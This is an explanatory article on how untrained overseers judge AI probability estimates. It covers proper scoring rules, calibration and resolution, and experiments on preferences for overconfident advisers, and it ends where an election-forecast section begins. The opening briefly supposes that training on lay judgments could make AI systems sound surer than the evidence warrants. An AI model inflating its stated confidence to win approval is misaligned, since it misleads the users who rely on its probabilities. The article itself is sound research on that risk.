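# How non-expert overseers judge well-calibrated probability estimates from AI systems

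## How a probability estimate is scored, and what counting hits rewards instead

AI systems often attach a probability to what they tell people, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain, a 12 per cent risk that a patient returns to hospital within a month, or 90 per cent confidence in an answer. The people who receive these numbers also judge the systems. An overseer is a person who judges an AI system's outputs and whose judgment affects whether others trust the system, use it or train it further. Many overseers have no statistical training. They may be patients, customers, jurors, or raters AI companies pay to compare answers.

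Non-expert overseers can struggle to judge probability estimates because a good estimate regularly looks wrong. A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. An overseer who counts the remaining 30 per cent as mistakes will underrate the system, and may come to prefer a rival that sounds surer. Whether non-expert overseers do this, and whether training on their judgments makes AI systems sound surer than they should, are empirical questions. Answering either question requires a standard for what makes one estimate better than another, and weather forecasters have had one since 1950.

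A single outcome can refute a probability estimate only if the estimate was 0 or 100 per cent. Suppose an AI system gives a 70 per cent chance that a set of legal papers will reach a court by Friday, and the papers arrive on Monday. This is only weak evidence against the estimate, because the papers had a 30 per cent chance of being late even if it was exactly right. If the true chance of arriving on time was 50 per cent, lateness was 1.7 times as likely as the estimate implied (0.5 against 0.3). If the papers had no chance of arriving on time, lateness was 3.3 times as likely, and no other explanation can raise that ratio further. A failed forecast of 95 per cent is more informative because the ratio can then reach 20.

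People tend to judge a decision or forecast by how things turned out instead of by what anyone could have known beforehand, a habit called outcome bias. Experimenters have measured it in judgments of medical and other decisions, but the complaint is much older. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) opens with a 1607 Latin epigram by John Owen, in which Ancus plans badly but luck makes him a wise man, while Cato plans prudently, fails, and is a fool "in popular opinion". Overseers have to look at outcomes, because there is nothing else to check a forecast against. They go wrong when they give a single outcome too much weight or misuse the stated probability.

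### Calibration is not enough

Overconfidence means stating probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the frequencies justify. In an early example from the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, grouped 85 rain forecasts by the probability the forecaster stated. It rained 7 per cent of the time in the lowest group (under 20 per cent) and only half the time in the highest (80 per cent and over). Rain was more frequent when the stated probability was high, so the forecasts carried information, but the forecaster needed to adjust the probabilities.

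A forecaster can also be well calibrated but uninformative. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30 per cent every morning is perfectly calibrated over the long run but helps nobody decide when to carry an umbrella. This forecaster lacks resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always restore reliability, their word for calibration, but cannot improve resolution. If events that a system rates at 95 per cent have long happened 70 per cent of the time, a user who knows the record can read its 95 as 70, but no similar adjustment would make the daily 30 per cent forecast more informative.

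### Scores that make honesty pay

Brier worried that forecasters under a bad scoring scheme learn to game it, and may predict something other than what they expect. He proposed penalizing the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome. In its present form, the Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The original version added the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. On that scale, ten real forecasts in Brier's paper scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30 per cent every time would have scored 0.42.

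Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and states *r*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *r* equals *p*, so the honest estimate has the lowest expected penalty. Any other estimate adds the square of its distance from *p*. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he hopes to beat the system by stating only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

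A scoring rule with this property is called proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is also strictly proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. Using natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave 95 per cent to an event that occurs scores 0.05, one who gave it 5 per cent scores 3.0, and one who called it impossible scores infinity.

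Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the principle behind proper scoring rules, in 1956. Leonard Savage made scoring rules part of the foundations of subjective probability in 1971, using them to elicit beliefs: a person who does best by being honest will report the probability they hold. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, whose 2007 journal version became the standard reference, showed how to build every such rule from a convex curve. The curve plots an honest forecaster's expected reward against the true probability. The expected reward from stating some fixed *r* is a straight line, and the rule is proper when, for every *r*, that line touches the curve at *r* without crossing it. A convex curve lies on or above all such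 lines, so a false report can never have a higher expected reward than a true one. Forecasting tournaments now use these rules, with the Brier score at Good Judgment Open and the logarithmic score at Metaculus, and AI developers have begun to use them as training rewards.

### Two forecasters of the same hundred events

Suppose there are a hundred unrelated events, each with a true chance of 0.7. Forecaster A says 0.7 every time, forecaster B says 0.95, and two others say 0.8 and 0.4. Seventy of the events happen. The table gives all four forecasters' scores under four rules.

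| Stated probability | Hits in 100 | Average probability placed on what happened (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (A) | 70 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 70 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 (B) | 70 | 0.68 | 0.2725 | 0.93 |
| 0.40 | 30 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.79 |

A and B tie if we count hits. If we instead score each forecaster by the probability they gave to what happened, B averages 0.68 and A averages 0.58, because B scores 0.95 on seventy occasions and 0.05 on the other thirty. Both proper scores rank A above B.

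The Brier score ranks B above the forecaster who says 0.4, but the logarithmic score ranks B lower because it penalizes near-certain forecasts more heavily when they fail. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Propriety guarantees only that, in the long run, nobody beats a forecaster who states the true probabilities. The choice between two flawed forecasters still depends on what the forecasts are for, so an overseer can reasonably prefer B to the 0.4 forecaster.

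A partition of the Brier score that Murphy published in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) locates B's fault. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas in a convenient form. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability, and find how often the event happened in each group. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

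Reliability is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and its observed frequency, averaged over all forecasts. Despite its name, a larger reliability term means worse calibration. Resolution is the squared gap between a group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency. It depends only on the events, so in the example it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for every forecaster. A and B each give the same probability every time, so each has a single group and zero resolution. A's reliability term is zero and B's is (0.95 − 0.7)² = 0.0625, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores.

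### Three lay rules

Few people without training would score forecasts by squared error. Their methods might vary more than the phrase "punishing calibration" suggests, and three rules need to be distinguished because they give forecasters different incentives.

**Hit counting** scores a forecast as right if the outcome given the higher probability occurred and wrong otherwise, regardless of how high that probability was. Statisticians call this the zero-one score, which Gneiting and Raftery class as proper but not strictly proper. B gets the same seventy hits by stating any probability above 0.5, so an overseer who only counts hits neither rewards nor penalizes overconfidence. If such an overseer trains a system, the training doesn't favor either 0.7 or 0.95 over the other.

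Hit counting does suit some users. Someone deciding whether to act has a threshold probability above which acting is worthwhile. The threshold is 10 per cent for a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, and 50 per cent for a bet at even odds. A and B are interchangeable for the even-odds bettor, because both numbers lead to the same bet. But for someone who should act only above 90 per cent, B's number is wrong advice on every one of the hundred events. Gneiting and Raftery describe the Brier score as giving equal weight to every threshold between 0 and 1, and B's extra 0.0625 comes entirely from users whose thresholds lie between 0.7 and 0.95. Hit counting reflects only the needs of users whose threshold is 50 per cent. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown quotes Murphy's view that ignoring uncertainty when making and communicating forecasts generally brings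 "the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

**Credit for confidence on hits** does reward overconfidence. The overseer thinks better of a forecaster who was sure and right than of one who was hesitant and right, but does not lower that opinion enough when the sure forecaster is wrong. The mildest version scores each forecast by the probability it placed on what happened. It penalizes B's bold failures at the same rate as it rewards bold successes, which is too little. Compared with A, B gains 0.25 on each of seventy hits and loses 0.25 on each of thirty misses, for a net gain of 0.10 per forecast. The best statement under this rule is 1.00, which scores 0.70 on average. Gneiting and Raftery reject the rule, called the linear score, as improper "despite its intuitive appeal". Under the Brier score, B's boldness gains 0.0875 on a hit and loses 0.4125 on a miss, nearly five times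 as much. An overseer who wants honest probabilities has to penalize confident misses that much more heavily than they reward confident hits, and there is no obvious reason why an untrained person would. Overseers who admire a confident hit and forget how confident the misses were favor B even more.

**Unequal blame for different misses** can lead to overconfidence or excessive caution, depending on which error people mind more. An event can happen after a low forecast or fail to happen after a high one, and people may resent one of these much more than the other. Suppose an overseer's displeasure is proportional to the squared error, but triples whenever the event happens. If the event's true chance is 0.7, a forecast of 0.875 minimises expected displeasure. If displeasure instead triples whenever the event doesn't happen, the forecast that minimises it is 0.44, which is below even odds.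 People aren't wrong to mind one error more, since a missed storm may really be worse than a needless warning. But each user can account for that difference by setting their own threshold for acting, and the stated probability should reflect only the evidence.

The extreme form of unequal blame is checking forecasts only after something terrible has happened. Lerch and colleagues call the result the forecaster's dilemma. Their examples include the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, after which an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter. (Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.) In their simulation, one forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information, and another adds a large constant to the same forecast. Their mean squared errors are 0.67 and 6.96 over all 10,000 cases, but 2.12 and 1.61 over the cases with the highest 5 per cent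 of outcomes, where the deliberately wrong forecaster has the lower error. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that a forecaster whom people check only after disasters can exaggerate without being caught, since nobody looks when the disaster fails to come. Both papers favour grouping forecasts by what the forecaster said, never by what happened.

Specialists face the same problem when they evaluate AI. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how three AI weather models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora) and the European weather centre's physics-based model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The AI models predicted too few extremes and their errors were mostly misses, while the physics-based model predicted extremes more often and its errors were mostly false alarms. The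 physics-based model tended to come out best when only record-breaking occasions were scored, but the AI models generally did under weighted scores that cover all occasions. One of those weighted scores can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, which favours models that predict fewer extremes. Although the forecasts gave a single temperature or wind speed rather than a probability, the models differed mainly in calibration and much less in their ability to tell one situation from another, and their ranking depended on which kind of error the judge chose to penalise more.

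### How many outcomes a fair judge needs

Even an overseer who follows none of these rules needs to see several outcomes before judging between A and B. Such an overseer can compare the probabilities that A and B gave to what actually happened. If B gave an event 0.95 and A gave it 0.7, the odds shift towards B by a factor of 1.36 when it happens. They shift towards A by a factor of 6 when it doesn't, because A had left that outcome 0.3 and B only 0.05. One miss therefore cancels nearly six hits. After a single outcome, B has the higher likelihood 70 per cent of the time, even though A's estimate is the correct one. After five outcomes, B is ahead only if all five events happened, which has a 17 per cent chance. After twenty, B's chance of being ahead is under 4 per cent.

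For a judge who starts undecided between two forecasters, the gap between their total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the one with the better score. The average gap per forecast is therefore the rate at which evidence accumulates. Between A and B it is 0.32. Odds of 20 to 1 in favour of A correspond to a total gap of 3.0, which takes about 9 forecasts on average. If B says 0.8 instead of 0.95, the average gap shrinks to 0.028 and the same odds take about 106 forecasts. So a judge can detect gross overconfidence fairly soon, but may miss moderate overconfidence even after recording a hundred outcomes. This example is also easier than judging a real system, because it has only two candidates and neither changes its number. A real system states many different probabilities, and a hundred outcomes spread over ten values leave about ten for each.

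The figures also assume that the events are unrelated and that the judge sees a fair selection of them. Dorst (2021), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, shows what happens when either assumption fails. In one example, someone draws a coin from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins and tosses it a hundred times. The reasonable forecast for each toss is 60 per cent heads, but all the tosses will land the same way, so a hundred results carry no more information about the forecaster than one. AI forecasts that all rest on one assumption behave similarly. Selection matters because anyone looks overconfident on the questions they got wrong, since they had some confidence in each answer and none was correct. An overseer who mainly remembers an AI system's failures is judging it on that kind of sample.

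Dorst also cautions that poor calibration is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than people suppose. A student with an outdated geography textbook will be confidently wrong but rational. The distinction between bad reasoning and bad data matters to philosophers and to whoever has to fix an AI system. It matters less to an overseer, because users should discount the system's numbers even if it reasons well from bad data.

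### When a preference for extreme forecasts makes sense

So far B was bound to be wrong, because every event had a chance of 0.7 and no one could know more. Suppose instead that half of the hundred events have a chance of 0.95 and half have a chance of 0.45, and that a third forecaster, C, can tell which is which. About seventy events still happen, and A, who cannot tell them apart, still has perfect calibration by saying 0.7 each time. C says 0.95 or 0.45 and has perfect calibration too. But the frequency in each of C's groups differs from the overall frequency by 0.25, so C's resolution is 0.0625 and C's Brier score is 0.21 − 0.0625 = 0.1475. Saying 0.95 instead of 0.7 worsened B's score by 0.0625 but improves C's by the same amount, because C says 0.95 only when the facts support it.

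Between two calibrated forecasters, the one with the more extreme numbers tells the listener more. Brier noted that the most useful forecasts generally fall into the extreme classes. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) later proved the general version: every proper score splits into parts for reliability and resolution, and being better informed, in a precise sense, improves the resolution part. Better information can also outweigh some overconfidence. A forecaster who knows what C knows but exaggerates, saying 0.99 and 0.3, has a Brier score of 0.16, which is still better than A's 0.21. Counting hits also rewards part of C's advantage: C has about 75 hits to A's 70, because C correctly bets against the 0.45 events. If the chances had been 0.8 and 0.6, C would have bet on every event, as A does, and their hit counts would have been the same.

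An overseer who prefers the confident forecaster may therefore be responding to a real sign of knowledge. The confidence heuristic, which takes a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge or accuracy, works where confidence and knowledge go together. It fails on B, who says 0.95 in the same words as C. The overseer can tell B and C apart only from a record of how their forecasts turned out. For that record to favour the right answer by 20 to 1 takes about 9 of the 95 per cent forecasts if the speaker is B, and about 15 if it is C.

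## Laboratory advisers and the preference for extreme probabilities

Psychologists have given untrained people a choice similar to the one between forecasters A and B, usually by inventing the advisers and writing their numbers. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that in earlier experiments with real advisers, stated confidence often correlated with accuracy, so listeners may have been rational to use it. With invented advisers, experimenters can remove that correlation by giving two advisers the same knowledge but different numbers. The results of such experiments seem to conflict, since people preferred an overconfident adviser in some and penalized one heavily in others.

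### Two advisers and twenty-four stocks

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested Yates and colleagues' 1996 suggestion that people prefer forecasters who state extreme probabilities. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who gave the chance that each of several stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the extreme one was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments. According to a Wake Forest University press release, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, the advisers judged 24 stocks, and two thirds of the participants said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

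The moderate and extreme advisers always predicted the same direction for a stock, and Sah and colleagues report that both were right about 18 of the 24 stocks. Where the moderate adviser correctly gave a stock a 65 per cent chance of rising, the extreme adviser said 80 per cent. Although the advisers had made the same number of correct calls, students in the third experiment tended to believe that the more confident one had made more. In the second and third experiments, students also thought that adviser was more knowledgeable. Both beliefs were associated with their preferences.

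Accurately counting how often each adviser was right neither rewards nor penalises overconfidence. But an overseer who relies on an impression instead of a count may overestimate how often the confident adviser was right, and so favour overconfidence.

Price and Stone explain the students' beliefs by the confidence heuristic, and a quantitative model built on it reproduced the basic pattern of their results. The heuristic probably matters most when a listener has little else to go on, as with a bare probability for a stock, which comes with no argument. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, expect it to have most influence on matters of judgment, where arguments are hard to formulate. When a problem has a correct answer, someone who knows it can sometimes persuade others by argument without sounding sure.

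Price and Stone's students also had a hard task, as a simplified version shows. Suppose the moderate adviser had said 75 per cent for every call and the extreme adviser 90 per cent, and each had got 18 calls right and six wrong. The moderate adviser would have the better Brier score, 0.19 against 0.21. But the extreme adviser's estimate would have been closer to the outcome on all 18 calls they got right. A student who asked after each stock which adviser had come closer would therefore have favoured the worse forecaster by 18 to 6. Even a student who started undecided between the two and did all the arithmetic correctly would have ended with odds of only about 9 to 1 in favour of the moderate adviser.

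### Why 90 per cent seems better than 70 per cent

In 2001, Keren and Teigen asked why lay people prefer a probability of .90 to one of .70. According to Sah and colleagues, they argued that extreme numbers separate the possible outcomes more clearly, especially when there are only two. Price and Stone accepted that their students may have liked the extreme adviser because his judgments were easier to tell apart, rather than because of the confidence heuristic.

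Preferring the forecaster who gives more extreme probabilities is reasonable if both forecasters are calibrated, and before seeing any results, a listener has no evidence that a 90% estimate is exaggerated. The preference is a mistake if it persists after the listener has seen that both forecasters were right equally often.

Yes-or-no questions make the error easy to make, because only a bold forecast can be close to the truth. Sah and colleagues give the example of a man who weighs 152 pounds. If the question is whether he weighs more than 150, a judge who is 100 per cent sure that he does is closer to the truth than one who is 51 per cent sure. If the question is how much he weighs, a judge can guess 151 pounds, which is nearly right, and still express little confidence in the guess. *The boundary effect: Perceived post hoc accuracy of prediction intervals* describes a meteorologist who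 gives El Niño a 60 per cent chance before it arrives. Listeners may feel that the forecast was on the right track but a bit too low, and some may think better of a vaguer colleague who had said "at least a 50% chance".

Bagchi and Ince found that people also prefer high probabilities to low ones that are equally far from 50 per cent. *Predicting the weather or the economy?* (2015) summarises their eight studies, in which people saw forecasts of 70 or 30 per cent, for instance that a team would win a basketball game, that a stock price would go up or that a book would get published. People judged the 70 per cent forecast to be more accurate and thought the forecaster was more confident, more trustworthy and had done more research. Yet in a game between two teams, a 30 per cent chance for one is a 70 per cent chance for the other, and the Brier score treats the two forecasts alike. Bagchi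 and Ince's explanation is that people focus on the event the forecaster names and neglect the alternative, so a low number seems like a weak forecast.

A forecaster could therefore gain trust without changing any belief, just by naming the likelier outcome. An AI system that gives a parcel a 30 per cent chance of arriving today may seem less reliable than one that gives it a 70 per cent chance of arriving later, although the two forecasts are the same. Overseers who respond this way are not rewarding overconfidence, since neither number is exaggerated. But they could misjudge how two systems compare if one usually names the likelier outcome and the other does not.

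### Unsure advisers and uncertain events

The experiments on stocks and basketball suggest that people dislike hearing about uncertainty. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that this claim conflates. An adviser may express doubt about their own judgment ("I'm not sure") or may report that the event itself could go either way ("there is a 60 per cent chance"). Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or, in two studies, chose between two advisers.

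As in earlier research, participants judged confident advisers more favourably than advisers who were "not sure". They did not mark advisers down for giving a numerical probability, giving a range of outcomes, or saying that one event was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose, they more often picked an adviser who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers benefit from expressing themselves confidently but not from claiming false certainty.

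For AI systems, this suggests that people do not object to a 70 per cent estimate in itself, and that apologetic wording around it could do more harm than the number. However, the studies do not show whether people would prefer A or B. Both forecasters give a probability without sounding unsure or claiming certainty, but B's is higher than the evidence supports. People who accept probabilities in general could still prefer the more extreme of two.

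Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, turned from studying what people think of uncertain advice to studying whether they follow it. They ran 12 preregistered studies with 17,615 participants, who could earn money for accurate predictions. In ten of the studies, American sports fans predicted a number such as the total points in a football game. The other two concerned COVID-19 deaths and other survey respondents' preferences. After making a prediction, each participant saw the best guess of a statistical model or, in two studies, of a human adviser. Some participants saw only the best guess, for example that two teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw a likely range, such as a 75 per cent chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own number or the adviser's.

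In all but one study, participants followed the advice more often when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The pattern held for wider and narrower intervals, for better and worse advice, and whether or not participants knew how the adviser had done before.

Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons. An adviser who pretends to know exactly what will happen may lack credibility with people who know that the world is uncertain. An interval also lets people check their own estimates. Someone who predicted 80 points and reads that the likely range is 30 to 60 has a reason to defer to the adviser. This second reason would apply even to people who don't care about an adviser's candour. The intervals in these studies came from past data, betting odds and published models, so the studies compared a reasonable interval with no interval. They did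 not test the overly narrow range that an overconfident adviser would give. Gaertig and Simmons cite work by Radzevick and Moore in which people tended to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates.

Listeners also differ in how they interpret confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and saw moderately confident advisers as more expert, unless the context suggested that the matter was close to certain. The reversal appeared both when people judged one forecaster and when they chose between several.

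Reflective overseers may not always judge forecasts well. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students with a greater need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) seemed to prefer the overconfident adviser more strongly. The discrepancy may arise because enjoying thought is a different trait from resisting a tempting wrong answer.

Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who made several predictions seemed more expert if their confidence varied from one to the next. Some could improve this impression by lowering their average confidence while varying it more. Variation is a sensible cue because forecasters like A and B, who never change their number, have no resolution. But a forecaster could seem just as expert by varying the numbers at random, so a listener still has to check whether the events given high numbers were the ones that happened.

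### Witnesses and weight estimates

Tenney and colleagues studied that kind of checking in 2007 and 2008, using invented eyewitnesses who testified about whether a suspect had been at the scene of a crime. When participants learned that a witness had made an error, a confident witness lost much more credibility than a less confident one. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun proposed that people begin with a presumption of calibration, meaning that they assume an informant's confidence matches what the informant knows unless they have evidence otherwise. This gives confident people an initial advantage. Once listeners can compare confidence with correctness, they judge by that comparison instead.

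When listeners have no record of an adviser's accuracy, the presumption of calibration and the confidence heuristic both predict that they will prefer the more confident adviser. Once they have a record, the presumption of calibration predicts that they should turn against an adviser whose confidence it does not support, while the heuristic predicts that confidence will still appeal to them, as it apparently did to Price and Stone's students.

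Sah and colleagues, who included one of the witness researchers, designed two experiments to test when each account holds. In the first, 184 people, most of them students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. For each stranger, they spread their probability over 14 ten-pound bands, from 90 to 230 pounds. They then saw which band an adviser had chosen and the adviser's stated confidence, and could revise their answer. The experimenters told them that the adviser had seen the whole body. Better estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes, under a version of the quadratic scoring rule, which belongs to the same family as the Brier score.

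Each participant had one of four fictional advisers. Two stated high confidence, averaging 95 per cent, and two stated low confidence, averaging 30 per cent. For the first five photographs, one adviser of each type always chose the correct weight band, and the other always missed by two to four bands. Participants saw the true weight after each of these photographs. The last five photographs came with correct advice but no stated confidence and no feedback. At the end, participants rated the adviser's competence, reliability and other qualities, and the experimenters averaged these ratings into a credibility score out of 5.

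The second experiment used 377 participants and only five photographs. Some participants again received free feedback, others received none, and the rest had to pay for it. The table shows the credibility ratings from the free-feedback conditions of both experiments. The last column, which is a calculation rather than a finding, gives the chance of such a run if the adviser's average stated confidence had been exactly right.

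| Adviser | Rating, first experiment | Rating, second experiment | Chance of the run if the stated confidence was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent confident, right five times | 4.00 | 4.41 | 77 per cent |
| 30 per cent confident, right five times | 3.67 | 4.27 | 0.24 per cent |
| 30 per cent confident, wrong five times | 2.84 | 2.98 | 17 per cent |
| 95 per cent confident, wrong five times | 2.23 | 2.39 | about 1 in 3 million |

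Accuracy made the largest difference. Confident advisers who were wrong ranked last in both experiments, as Tenney and colleagues would expect. Confidence helped accurate advisers a little in the first experiment, but the difference in the second (4.41 versus 4.27) was not statistically significant.

Sah and colleagues also measured persuasiveness, which is how far participants moved from their own estimate towards the adviser's after hearing the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. In the first experiment, participants moved 0.84 of the way towards accurate advisers and 0.54 of the way towards inaccurate ones, even though the inaccurate advisers had missed every time and were rated poorly. The adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how far participants moved.

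Without feedback, participants could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, and both their ratings of advisers and their use of the advice depended on confidence. They rated confident advisers at 3.54 and unconfident ones at 3.20, and moved 0.93 of the way towards the confident advisers and 0.60 of the way towards the unconfident ones. This is roughly how someone who took the stated confidence at face value should behave, given that the adviser had seen a better photograph. Participants seem to have been more cautious in rating advisers than in following them. They rated a confident adviser with no known record well below one they had seen to be right (3.54 against 4.41), but followed the two about equally.

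Participants who had to pay for feedback could buy it one photograph at a time for one lottery ticket, a high price given that a perfect answer earned only two. They bought it on about 22 per cent of occasions. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53 per cent checked at least once, compared with 35 per cent of those with a confident adviser. This difference need not reflect laziness, because a listener who presumes calibration has less reason to check an adviser who claims 95 per cent confidence. But it does make an overconfident adviser less likely to be caught.

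People who never bought feedback moved 0.83 of the way towards confident advisers and 0.42 towards unconfident ones. Among those who did buy it, the figures were 0.67 and 0.68. Feedback may have removed the influence of confidence, but participants chose whether to buy it, and those who did may have been less influenced by confidence from the start.

### What "calibration" means in these experiments

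Tenney and colleagues define good calibration as "being confident when right and unconfident when wrong", and Sah and colleagues use the term the same way. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue to their credibility* also calls people well calibrated if they are confident when accurate and hesitant when inaccurate. This differs from agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Forecaster A's probabilities match the frequencies, but A is not well calibrated in the psychologists' sense, being exactly as confident on the 30 misses as on the 70 hits.

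The psychologists' test is closer to a test of resolution, because it rewards forecasters who state higher confidence in the cases they get right. Nobody could pass it perfectly on uncertain yes-or-no questions, because a forecaster who knew which answers were going to be wrong would change them.

If participants in Sah and colleagues' experiments had been judging calibration in the frequency sense, they would have ranked the advisers differently. An adviser who claims 30 per cent confidence and is then right five times running has almost certainly stated far too low a number, whereas five misses in a row would be unsurprising at that confidence. Yet participants rated the adviser who was right far above the one who was wrong, by 4.27 to 2.98 in the second experiment. They judged advisers mainly by accuracy and penalised confident errors more heavily. This is a reasonable way to choose an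 adviser, since a listener can learn to put more confidence in a modest expert's answers than the expert does, but it does not detect calibration.

In the first experiment, high confidence raised the rating of an accurate adviser by 0.33 and lowered that of an inaccurate one by 0.61. In the second, it raised the rating by 0.14 and lowered it by 0.59. The loss was therefore about two to four times the gain. Under the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, moving a forecast from 30 to 95 per cent improves the score by 0.49 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.81 if it doesn't, a ratio of 1.7. By this measure, untrained people penalised confident mistakes at least as heavily as the Brier score does.

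However, every adviser was either right five times or wrong five times, so no participant had to weigh hits against misses. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 70 per cent estimates will have a mixed record over any long run. The experiments show that people turn against an adviser who claims 95 per cent confidence and is never right, but did not test whether people would forgive a 70 per cent forecaster for missing three times in ten, or see that a 95 per cent forecaster with the same misses is worse. Price and Stone came closer to testing this, and their students chose the overconfident adviser.

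### Which differences in design matter

Sah and colleagues offer several explanations for why their results differ from Price and Stone's. The students who judged the stock advisers did not have to predict the stocks themselves and apparently had no money at stake, so they may have paid less attention to the results. The two stock advisers were right and wrong on the same forecasts, so they differed only in their confidence. That difference was only 15 percentage points, compared with 65 in the weight experiments, and people may not have noticed that the more confident adviser was overconfident. The stock forecasts also concerned yes-or-no outcomes, which make the most confident adviser look best when the forecast is right.

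A later study helps to choose between these explanations. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had people watch a cloud of dots for half a second, point in the direction some of the dots were moving together, and state their confidence. Participants then saw an artificial adviser's direction and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the true direction. An answer within ten degrees of it counted as accurate, and participants earned money for accuracy. They worked with each of seven advisers for 54 trials. The analysis covers 89 people, 46 in a first experiment and 43 in a second.

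Two of the advisers were as accurate as the participant on average, but one stated confidence 20 points higher than the participant and the other 20 points lower. In the first experiment, participants averaged 69 per cent confidence and 46 per cent accuracy. The less confident adviser would therefore have averaged about 49 per cent confidence, close to its accuracy, and the more confident one about 89 per cent. The choice between these two advisers is nearly the choice between A and B, with plenty of feedback and a mixed record for each adviser.

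Participants gave more weight to advisers with higher average confidence, whatever the advisers' accuracy. In the fitted model, a difference in average confidence had almost the same effect as an equal difference in accuracy (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.29). Zonca and colleagues compared participants with an ideal statistical judge who had the same information, and found that participants relied too much on average confidence and far too little on accuracy. Participants discounted inflated confidence, but less than half as much as the ideal judge did.

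These participants made their own estimates, had money at stake and answered a question with many possible answers, so inattention and yes-or-no outcomes cannot fully explain the influence of confidence. A small gap between advisers cannot explain it either, since the two advisers' average confidence differed by 40 points. The most likely remaining explanation is that the advisers' records were mixed. People go by results when an adviser is always right or always wrong, but confidence keeps some influence when the adviser has both hits and misses. The influence was modest here. Based on the model, the 40-point difference moved final answers by about a tenth of the distance between the participant's estimate and the adviser's. The more general problem was that participants gave advice too little weight. They moved 0.36 of the way towards advisers who were, on average, as accurate as they were,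 when 0.5 would have been right.

Mixed records also made it hard for participants to judge what Tenney and colleagues call calibration. One of the seven advisers was much more confident when right than when wrong, while another's confidence had no relation to correctness. Participants could tell which advisers were more accurate, but after 54 trials with each of these two, participants' estimates of how closely confidence had tracked correctness did not differ significantly between them. Participants' behaviour was a little more sensitive than their estimates, since they responded somewhat more to an adviser's confidence when it was more informative than their own.

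In the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues removed the need to learn about the advisers from feedback. Before starting with each adviser, participants saw its average accuracy and confidence beside their own, with a graph of how confident it was when right and when wrong. They could now tell the advisers apart on all these measures, but they still gave too much weight to average confidence. Overall, they used the advice no better than participants who had seen only the feedback.

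## Election and sports forecasts judged by who won

The public usually has only one result to go on when it judges an election forecast, whereas experimenters can show people an adviser's whole record. The best-known case is the US presidential election of 2016, which Donald Trump won although all the prominent statistical models had made Hillary Clinton the favourite. According to iMediaEthics, the final forecast from FiveThirtyEight, the site Nate Silver founded, gave Clinton a 71.4 per cent chance, and the New York Times gave her 85 per cent. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that forecasters' estimates of her chances ranged from 70 to 99 per cent.

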